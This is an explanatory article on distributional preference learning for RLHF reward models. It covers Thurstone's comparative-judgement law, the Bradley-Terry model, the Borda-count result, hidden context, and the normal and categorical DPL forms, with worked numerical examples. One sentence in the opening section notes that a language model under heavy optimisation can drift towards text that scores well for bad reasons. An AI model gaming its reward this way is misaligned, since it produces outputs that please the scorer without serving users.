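# Distributional preference learning: normal versus categorical reward distributions

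## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Distributional preference learning (DPL) is a way of training reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. An ordinary reward model learns from human judgements to give each response a single number, while a DPL model uses the same judgements to learn a probability distribution over numbers for each response. This distinguishes a response people disagree about from one that everybody finds mediocre. Researchers proposed two forms of the method in 2023. One gives each response a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the other spreads probability over a fixed list of values. Both modify the reward model in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The normal form goes back to a law that a psychologist published in 1927.

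### From comparisons to a trained model

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write it themselves, so in RLHF an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the president may have changed since its last update. The annotator prefers the second answer.

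Some developers record more than which response an annotator prefers. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows one interface with a button for ties and another, from Anthropic's early work, with an eight-point scale that has no neutral middle. Almost everyone then discards the extra detail and trains on pairs with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, with a loss that accounted for how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its successor dropped the term because the gains had diminished.

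Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, $r(x, y)$, for the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. That number estimates the response's utility, the unobserved value a judge places on it.

Utilities can't be observed, so a reward model has to be fitted to the recorded choices. This requires a rule that turns two rewards into a probability that one response beats the other. The standard method is then maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten annotators compare responses $a$ and $b$, and seven choose $a$. If each chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$, which peaks at $p = 0.7$. Maximum likelihood therefore sets the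 two rewards so that the rule gives $a$ a 0.7 probability of beating $b$. A real reward model is fitted to a whole dataset at once, with one set of parameters for every pair, so a judgement on one response also changes the rewards of similar responses.

The fitted reward then trains the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. A reward model is only an estimate, though, and a language model under heavy optimisation can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the survey's notation, training looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

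$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. As Liu and colleagues show, the exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Nothing about a response except its reward enters that factor.

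By late 2026, learning a reward from human comparisons had become one of several training methods. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists it beside supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used, for example, when the answer to a mathematics problem can be checked. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on open models from NVIDIA, describes RLHF with newly collected preference data as still the main training for chat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing reward models that output a single number with a language model that grades responses against written rubrics and needs few human annotations.

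### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The rule that turns two values into a probability of winning is much older than language models. In 1927 Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, was working on scales for qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which can only be measured by asking people which specimen is better. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* started from the fact that an observer who compares the same pair twice may answer differently the second time. Thurstone concluded that the value an observer perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and varies more when the specimen is ambiguous than when it is clear.

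In today's terms, each item has a normally distributed utility. Item $a$ has mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and item $b$ has $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$. On any one occasion the observer draws a value for each and prefers the item with the higher draw. The difference between two jointly normal quantities is itself normal, here with mean $m = \mu_a - \mu_b$ and variance $s^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\sigma_a\sigma_b$, and $a$ wins whenever that difference is above zero. This gives the law:

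$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether the two fluctuations tend to rise and fall together within a single judgement.

If $a$'s mean reward is one unit higher than $b$'s, both standard deviations are 1, and $\rho = 0$, then $a$ wins 76% of comparisons. Raising $\sigma_b$ to 3 with the means unchanged reduces this to 62%, because $b$ now has many more very good and very bad draws. If $\sigma_b$ is returned to 1 and $\rho$ is raised to 0.5, $a$ wins 84%, because part of the noise now shifts both rewards together and cancels in the comparison.

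Thurstone used the law in reverse, to estimate the means from observed proportions, and set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

Case I is the full law for one observer who compares every pair many times. If every pair has its own $\rho$, the problem has no solution, because each observed proportion adds an unknown. Thurstone therefore assumed that $\rho$ is the same for every pair. For $n$ items there are then $n(n-1)/2$ observed proportions and $2n-1$ unknowns: $\rho$, plus a mean and a standard deviation for every item except one, which sets the zero point and the unit. At least five items are needed, which gives ten equations for nine unknowns.

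Case II applies the same equation to a group of people who each judge every pair once. This is the case closest to reward modelling. For a single observer, Thurstone got the normal distribution by definition, because he spaced the scale so that the fluctuations on it were normal. For a group, he conceded that normality was an assumption, and he called it safe only if the judges did not split into camps that liked or disliked certain features of a specimen on principle. Annotators who disagree about politics, or about how blunt an assistant should be, look a lot like a group split in this way.

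In Case III, the correlation $\rho$ is zero. Thurstone considered two opposing effects on $\rho$. An observer in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, which makes it positive, while a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes it negative. For complicated material such as handwriting, he thought the contrast effect was slight and zero was a safe guess. Normal reward models such as the one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) use Case III, with $\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$ in the denominator.

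Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations do not differ grossly, with one perhaps 10% to 50% larger than the other. The square root is then close to $0.707(\sigma_a + \sigma_b)$, which makes the equations linear. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the approximation gives 1.77, and the true value is 1.80. The approximation made hand calculation much easier, but that matters very little now.

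Case V makes all the standard deviations equal. With that common value as the unit, the law shrinks to

$$\mu_a - \mu_b = 1.4142\, x_{ab},$$

where $x_{ab}$ is the observed proportion of wins for $a$ put through the inverse of $\Phi$. Each item now has one number, its mean. Thurstone recommended this case only for coarse work and wrote that its assumption "should not be made without experimental test".

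### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward modelling nonetheless settled on a close relative of Case V. In the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of $a$ is $e^{r_a}$, this becomes

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \mathrm{logistic}(r_a - r_b).$$

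Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. In the earlier example with seven votes out of ten, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The probabilities depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change none of them, and the zero point is arbitrary.

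For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{logistic}\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Minimising the average of this loss over the dataset is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The magnitude of its slope with respect to the gap is the model's probability for the response the annotator did not choose, so a choice changes the rewards more when the model gave it a lower probability. If half the annotators choose $a$ and half choose $b$, the gradients cancel only when $r_a = r_b$.

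The Bradley-Terry model includes noise, although no $\sigma$ appears in these formulas. Fang and colleagues write the utility of a response as its reward plus a random draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A standard Gumbel draw has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and this is the same for every response, whether it is a multiplication result or a joke about religion. Case V with the same standard deviation gives winning probabilities that differ from Bradley-Terry's by at most about two and a half percentage points. Bradley-Terry therefore fixes the noise in advance and leaves only one number per response, its reward, to estimate from the data.

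Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, does not avoid this problem. It uses the same formula, with the reward expressed through the language model's own probabilities.

### What one number loses

When judges split 50/50 on a pair of responses, both responses may be middling and the judges may have chosen almost at random, or one may be middling and the other a joke that half the judges love and half hate. The votes on that pair alone can't distinguish these cases, and Bradley-Terry gives the two responses equal rewards in both. Training on those rewards then multiplies the probabilities of the middling answer and the divisive joke by the same factor. A developer who wants to avoid responses that half the users hate can't use the reward to identify them.

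Comparisons with a third item can reveal that two items with the same mean differ in spread. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three imagined handwriting specimens. B and C have the same mean excellence, but judges agree closely about B and vary widely about C. A is clearly worse than B, and judges agree about it too. Judges prefer B to C 50% of the time. They prefer B to A perhaps 90% or 95% of the time, but C to A only 70% or 80% of the time, because many judges rate C lower than the average judge rates A.

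Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce that pattern, because a tie between B and C implies equal rewards, and options with equal rewards must beat A equally often. If B beats A 93% of the time, C beats A 75% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time, with the same number of votes on each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit gives 86%, 82% and 57% instead. It also gives C a lower reward than B although their means are equal, so the fitted reward depends partly on spread as well as on the mean. Thurstone's Case III fits all three proportions exactly if C's standard deviation is about 2.9 times that of A and B.

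Training on vote shares instead of a single chosen response keeps more information than a majority label does, but a Bradley-Terry model can represent that information only as the gap between two rewards. As Fang and colleagues point out, disagreement between annotators shrinks this gap and shows up nowhere else. A small gap can therefore mean either that the responses are similar or that the annotators disagree about which is better.

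The single reward score reflects much more than quality. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used to collect the choice. The annotator's psychology and culture are part of hidden context, the DPL literature's term for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

### Disagreement and ignorance

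Statisticians distinguish two sources of uncertainty that are easy to confuse here. One, aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that more data of the same kind would not remove. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different language models, and asks which is better. If half of all readers prefer the one in neat rhyming couplets and half prefer the looser one, asking another ten thousand readers will still produce a nearly even vote, because readers' preferences differ.

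Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. Suppose four annotators compare two explanations of a tax rule and three prefer the first. The best guess is that 75% of all annotators would prefer it, but the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 95%. With 300 votes out of 400, the guess is the same but the standard error is about 2 points. In the classical results that Liu and colleagues review, the error in fitted rewards similarly falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

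A Bradley-Terry reward is a point estimate, so it records neither kind of uncertainty. One kind can be large when the other is small. An even split among a thousand votes leaves almost no doubt about the share, though it shows a great deal of disagreement. With only two votes, an even split could come from a divided public or from a nearly unanimous one with a single dissenter in the sample. Thurstone's $\sigma$ is aleatoric, and so is the spread that DPL is designed to learn. More comparisons can help estimate that spread more precisely, but they give no reason to expect it to shrink.

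## The 2023 proposal: a distribution for each response, in two forms

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed both forms of DPL in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They argued that an ordinary reward model already settles disagreements between annotators, using a voting rule that its developers never chose. Learning a distribution for each response would at least let developers see where the disagreements are. An earlier workshop version was titled *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, and the final paper still devotes more of its argument to diagnosing this problem than to the new method.

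### Hidden context

In the paper's formal model, response $a$ has utility $u(a, z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, drawn at random for each comparison. The annotator picks the response with the higher utility given $z$, and flips a coin if the two are equal. The probability $p(a, b)$ that $a$ beats $b$ is therefore the share of contexts in which $a$ has the higher utility, plus half the share in which they tie.

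Siththaranjan and colleagues group four familiar problems under this heading. First, an annotator may know something that the model doesn't, such as the date, which matters if preferences shift with the day of the week or the month. Second, a developer may pool answers to different questions. Annotators judged helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and harmlessness in another, and a reward model trained on both doesn't receive the question as an input. The researchers found that such a model could still infer the question, because the two parts contain very different prompts, so they relabelled half of the data for their experiments. Third, annotators differ from one another, but reward models usually train on their choices without data on who made them. Fourth, a single annotator makes mistakes. If the mistake on each response is an independent standard normal draw added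 to a fixed utility, the model reduces to Thurstone's Case V.

Representing a careless click and a deep moral objection with the same variable keeps the mathematics simple, but makes them indistinguishable in every later step of the method.

The paper illustrates the danger with an invented company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from a mention, while the other 20% gain 20. The mention is worth 3.2 units on average. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to votes between the two answers, with and without the mention, scores the one with it 1.39 lower, because 80% of the votes went against it and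 the votes don't record how much each customer gains or loses.

### Bradley-Terry fitting as a Borda count

With two responses, the one that most annotators prefer gets the higher reward. With more than two, the paper's main theorem gives the ranking. It uses the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The paper's version is an average winning probability over all $n$ responses:

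$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a, b),$$

where the sum includes $a$ against itself, which counts as one half.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward. Under those conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit gives $a$ a higher reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in $r_a$ makes no difference, which requires

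$$\sum_{c \neq a} \mathrm{logistic}(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c).$$

The left side is the expected number of other responses that $a$ beats under the model, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. If we add one half to each side, for the comparison of $a$ with itself, and divide by $n$, the right side becomes the Borda count and the left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(t)$ is the average of $\mathrm{logistic}(t - r_c)$ over all responses $c$. Since $f$ is strictly increasing and the same for every response, a response with a higher reward has a higher Borda count.

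The result is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link between the two rankings. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, proved a version for direct preference optimisation and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Their version requires every annotator to rank all the responses. It also requires a chain of recorded wins from any response to any other, since a response that never loses would otherwise get an infinite reward. In CoVal, a dataset of human preferences from OpenAI, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of preferences meet the second requirement. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid infinite rewards by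 adding a small penalty on squared rewards, and the theorem still holds.

### An example in which the order flips

The paper constructs three options to show how far a Borda ranking can depart from expected utility, the average of $u(a, z)$ over contexts. The hidden context $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Option $a$ is worth 10 when $z$ is at most 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Option $b$ is worth 3 when $z$ is at most 0.9 and 1 otherwise. Option $c$ is always worth 2. The last column gives the rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, with the reward for $c$ set to 0.

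| Option | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| $b$ | 3 in 90%, 1 in 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| $c$ | 2 in all | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Option $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of comparisons and beats $c$ in 60%, while $b$ beats $c$ in 90%. The Borda count of $a$ is $(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57$, and that of $b$ is $(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60$. So $b$ ranks first, although $a$ has more than twice the expected utility of $b$ and wins most comparisons against each rival. The fitted rewards imply that $a$ beats $b$ 46% of the time and $c$ 74% of the time, instead of the 60% observed for both. These errors cancel in the average win rate of $a$, and the fit only has to match that average.

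Another identity in the paper explains the flip. A response's Borda count equals its average percentile among all the responses, computed separately within each context. In the contexts that favour $a$, its utility of 10 ranks it first, but a utility of 3.01 would too, whereas expected utility counts the full 10. The authors don't see this as simply a defect of Borda count, because a rule that counts intensity in full can let whoever has the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

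Social-choice theorists have defended Borda for a related reason. According to Halpern and colleagues, it ranks broadly acceptable responses above polarising ones, which its critics call a bias towards blandness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate the criticism with summaries of three lengths. One third of users give long summaries a utility of 4 and short ones 0, another third do the reverse, and the rest give both 0. Everyone gives medium summaries 1. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, but medium ones have the highest Borda count because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with either of the others.

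The ranking also depends on which other responses developers happened to sample, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Unlimited data would not fix this, because the Borda count by definition depends on that share.

Annotators can also gain by lying. Suppose the contexts in the three-option example are people, so 60% of annotators like $a$ best and $b$ second. If one in five of these annotators falsely reports preferring $c$ to $b$, then $b$'s winning rate against $c$ falls from 90% to 78%, $b$'s Borda count drops to 0.56, and $a$ comes first.

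In practice a reward model can't give every response the reward that fits best, because it computes all rewards from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when rewards are linear in fixed features of the response, the fitted model can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. A true Borda count never does that. The rule also changes if developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, as many do. This implements Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win and would put $a$ first in the example.

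### When the two rankings agree

Each response's utility can be written as its mean plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by expected utility if these deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, and if the difference between two deviations has some probability of falling just above zero. Normal and uniform deviations both meet these conditions. Of two responses, the one with the higher mean then beats any third response at least as often as the other does, and it beats the other more than half the time, so it has the higher Borda count.

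The three options fail this test badly, with standard deviations of 4.9, 0.6 and 0. Real prompts probably fail it too, since judges agree more closely about an arithmetic answer than about a eulogy. Bradley-Terry is therefore a reasonable guide to average utility when judges disagree about equally over every response, but it becomes unreliable when some responses are much more divisive than others.

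A developer who knew the hidden context could add it as an input, or train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. Often, though, nobody recorded the context, for instance when annotators read the same instructions differently. A better rule for producing one number would not solve the problem either, because the paper also proves that comparisons cannot in general identify expected utility. DPL starts with the more modest aim of detecting hidden context. In a talk the same month, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detection the main use of the method and recommended looking more carefully at the data wherever the variance is high.

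### The mean-and-variance model

A DPL model differs from an ordinary reward model only in its last layer and its loss, which is why Hadfield-Menell described it as "almost a drop in replacement". Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They gave the ordinary reward model one output, the mean-and-variance model two and the categorical model ten. The other settings were the same for all three, including batches of two comparisons and a learning rate that fell from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

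Both DPL models follow Thurstone in treating a comparison as two random draws, one from each response's distribution, with the higher draw determining which response is preferred. Both models assume that the draws are independent.

In the mean-and-variance model, the first output is the mean, $\hat\mu(a) = f_1(a)$. The second can be any number, positive or negative, so it first goes through the softplus function to become a standard deviation:

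$$\hat\sigma(a) = \log\left(1 + e^{f_2(a)}\right).$$

Softplus is always positive. It turns an output of 0 into a standard deviation of 0.69, an output of 5 into 5.01 and an output of −5 into 0.007.

The difference between the two draws is again normal, so the loss when an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is the negative logarithm of Thurstone's Case III:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad m = \hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b), \qquad s = \sqrt{\hat\sigma(a)^2 + \hat\sigma(b)^2},$$

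where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference.

Suppose the model gives $a$ a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and $b$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The difference has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 4} = 2.24$. The predicted probability that $a$ wins is $\Phi(1/2.24) = \Phi(0.447)$, or about 0.67. The loss is 0.40 if the annotator chooses $a$ and 1.12 if the annotator chooses $b$.

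After a choice of $b$, the Bradley-Terry loss can fall only if the two rewards move closer together or change places. The distributional loss can also fall if either distribution gets wider, because this makes a choice of the response with the lower mean more likely. In the example, the slope of the loss is 0.49 with respect to each mean, 0.20 with respect to $b$'s standard deviation and 0.10 with respect to $a$'s. A choice of $a$ instead narrows both distributions. If the two means were equal, the prediction would be 50% whatever the spreads, so, as in Thurstone's handwriting example, only comparisons with clearly better or worse responses can show how divisive a response is.

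The spreads must also account for all the inconsistency in the data, because as both standard deviations shrink towards zero, the predicted probability for the response with the higher mean approaches 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate uncertainty, describes a variant in which the draws go through the Bradley-Terry formula, so the higher draw is only more likely to win. With the numbers above, $a$ would then have about a 64% chance of winning, and shrinking the spreads to zero would return the ordinary Bradley-Terry prediction of 73%. The learned spread in that variant covers only the disagreement beyond Bradley-Terry's built-in noise, so standard deviations from the two models measure different things.

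### The categorical model

The categorical model drops the bell curve and fixes the possible utilities in advance. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten bins, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, at 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on. The ten outputs go through a softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that they become positive probabilities that sum to one:

$$\hat p_i(a) = \frac{e^{f_i(a)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(a)}}.$$

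To find the probability that $a$ beats $b$, the model goes through every combination of a bin $u_i$ for $a$ and a bin $u_j$ for $b$. It multiplies their probabilities and counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. The loss when the annotator chooses $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \hat p_i(a)\,\hat p_j(b)\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j. \end{cases}$$

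Ties need a rule here because two draws often land in the same bin, whereas two draws from normal distributions almost never coincide.

Three bins are enough to work through by hand. Let the bins be 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for $a$ and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for $b$. The nine combinations are:

| | $b$ at 0 | $b$ at 0.5 | $b$ at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ at 0 | 0.03, tie | 0.04, $b$ wins | 0.03, $b$ wins |
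| $a$ at 0.5 | 0.09, $a$ wins | 0.12, tie | 0.09, $b$ wins |
| $a$ at 1 | 0.18, $a$ wins | 0.24, $a$ wins | 0.18, tie |

The probabilities of a win for $a$ add up to 0.51 and those of a tie to 0.33. Half of the tie probability goes to $a$, so its probability of winning is $0.51 + 0.165 = 0.675$, almost the same as in the normal example. The loss is 0.39 if the annotator chooses $a$ and 1.12 if the annotator chooses $b$.

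The loss uses only the order of the bins. Moving the middle bin from 0.5 to 0.2 would leave the 0.675 unchanged but would change the mean and variance that a developer calculates from the result.

The authors also added an entropy bonus, which they found useful for keeping training stable. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} \hat p_i(a) \log \hat p_i(a).$$

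Entropy is 0 when all the probability is in one bin and 2.30 when it is spread evenly over the ten bins. Training subtracts 0.1 times the average entropy from the loss, so this term lowers the loss by 0.23 more for a completely flat distribution than for one with all the probability in one bin.

They called the bonus small, but it affects what the spread means. Suppose every judge prefers $a$ to $b$. The model could put $a$ entirely in the top bin and $b$ entirely in the bottom one. It could also spread $a$ over the top five bins and $b$ over the bottom five, which predicts the choices just as well and adds a bonus of 0.16. If this were the only pair, training would therefore lead to the wide distributions even though the judges all agree. Comparisons with other responses limit how wide the distributions can get, but some of the spread in a categorical model may still come from the bonus.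 The mean-and-variance model has no such bonus.

### From a distribution to a diagnosis or a score

For a whole dataset, the paper summarises the effect of hidden context with a version of $r^2$, the explained variance familiar from regression. With $a$ drawn uniformly from the responses,

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the means across responses, and the denominator is that variance plus the average variance of the responses' distributions. For a categorical model, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the bin values under the model's probabilities. An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that the response alone determines its utility. The authors attribute the remaining share, $1 - r^2$, to hidden context.

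If a DPL model recovered the three options' true distributions exactly, the variance of the means would be 2.99 and the average variance within options would be 8.12. $r^2$ would then be 0.27, and hidden context would account for the other 73% of the total variance. The individual variances are 24 for $a$, 0.36 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, so a developer could see that nearly all the disagreement is about $a$.

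The entropy bonus can lower $r^2$ only in the categorical model, so an $r^2$ value from one form is a poor benchmark for the other. Comparing datasets under the same form is safer.

For training a language model, the authors suggest a risk-averse score, which counts the low end of a distribution more heavily than the mean does. They used the 0.01-quantile, the value with 1% of the distribution below it. For a normal distribution this is

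$$\hat\mu(a) - 2.33\,\hat\sigma(a).$$

A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 scores −3.65, while one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 scores −0.66, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean. In a categorical model, the quantile is the lowest bin at which the cumulative probability reaches 1%. In the three-bin example, both responses have at least 10% of their probability in the lowest bin, so both score 0.

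The 0.01-quantile of the true utilities is 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, so this score puts $c$ first, whereas expected utility puts $a$ first and the Borda count puts $b$ first. A group slightly larger than 1% of judges is enough to determine a response's score, which may be sensible when the concern is serious harm but seems excessive for matters of taste. Risk aversion is also a rule for settling disagreements, but developers choose it openly and can adjust it by changing the quantile.

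### Disagreement and scarce data

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that DPL's spread is meant to capture hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data. A DPL model therefore does not indicate how reliable its distribution is. It has one set of parameters and produces one mean and standard deviation, or one list of ten probabilities, for any response, including a kind that never appeared in training. In the decomposition that *RewardUQ* uses, epistemic uncertainty is the variation in predictions across different parameters that could plausibly have produced the data. Measuring it requires an additional method, such as training several models and comparing their predictions. A narrow distribution from a single DPL model may reflect agreement among judges or may be a poor guess about unfamiliar text, and a risk-averse score would treat both as safe.

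## What each form assumes about how people disagree

Both forms of DPL predict a vote by drawing one utility for each response and comparing the two draws. They allow different shapes of utility distribution, so they can reproduce different patterns of disagreement. These differences follow by arithmetic from the two loss functions, so we can derive them with small invented examples instead of training a model. Mathematicians proved several of the general results long before DPL, partly by studying dice.

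### When the majority and the mean disagree

Suppose every judge values response $b$ at 0.5, while 60% of judges value response $a$ at 0.75 and the other 40% value it at 0. Response $a$ gets 60% of the votes, but its mean utility is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, which is lower than $b$'s 0.5.

A mean-and-variance model cannot give $a$ a lower mean than $b$ and also predict that $a$ wins 60% of the time. The difference between the two reward draws is normally distributed around the difference between the means, so $a$ wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. To predict 60%, the model must put the mean of $a$ above that of $b$ by 0.253 times the standard deviation of the difference between the draws. If $a$ has the lower mean, a wider spread only moves the prediction towards 50%.

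A categorical model with bins at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 can represent the example exactly. The ten bins of the 2023 model include neither 0.5 nor 0.75, but 5/9 and 7/9 are close enough. With those bins, the mean of $a$ is 0.47, the mean of $b$ is 0.56, and $a$ still wins 60% of the votes. However, the votes don't determine which bins the model uses. Moving the upper 60% of $a$ to the bin at 1 would leave the predicted vote unchanged but raise the mean of $a$ to 0.6, wrongly putting it above that of $b$.

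The restriction on the normal form comes from its symmetry, so switching to a uniform, logistic or heavy-tailed Student's t distribution would not remove it. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, a paper about comparing treatments in clinical trials, showed that when two independent quantities have symmetric densities, the one that wins a majority has the higher centre. Against a response to which everyone assigns the same value, $a$ wins a majority when its median exceeds that value, and in a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean. In the example, $a$ has a median of 0.75 but a mean of 0.45.

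A good fit to the votes would not rule out this problem. Votes depend only on the order of utilities, so stretching the utility scale doesn't change them. Demler and Demler use this fact to extend their result to log-normal distributions, whose logarithms are normal. Suppose the logarithm of $a$'s utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that of $b$'s has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A mean-and-variance model with those four numbers predicts exactly how often $b$ wins, which is 60% of the time, but the average utility of $a$ is 7.4 and that of $b$ is 1.9.

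The normal form assumes that a single scale makes every response's distribution normal. Thurstone saw this as something to test. He wrote that if an experimenter spaces the scale so that judgements of one specimen are normal, the same spacing should also make judgements of the other specimens normal. Even when it does, the model's means are averages on that scale, which may not be the scale a developer cares about.

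### Majorities that go in a circle

With normal reward distributions, majority preferences can't form a cycle, because the option with the higher mean usually wins. If $a$ usually beats $b$ and $b$ usually beats $c$, then $a$ has a higher mean than $c$ and usually beats it too. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) gives this proof in an appendix.

With categorical reward distributions, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose response $a$ is worth 2, 4 or 9, $b$ is worth 1, 6 or 8, and $c$ is worth 3, 5 or 7, with each response's three values equally likely. Of the nine equally likely combinations of $a$ and $b$, $a$ is higher in five, because its 9 exceeds all three values of $b$ and its 2 and 4 each exceed the 1. Similarly, $b$ is higher than $c$ in five combinations (three with its 8 and two with its 6), and $c$ is higher than $a$ in five (two with its 7, two with its 5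 and one with its 3). Each response is therefore preferred to the next with probability 5/9, or 56%, although all three have a mean of 5. The 2023 model can represent this cycle exactly, because dividing the values by 9 puts them on its bins. A mean-and-variance model cannot, because it must give at least one of the three majority preferences a probability of 50% or less.

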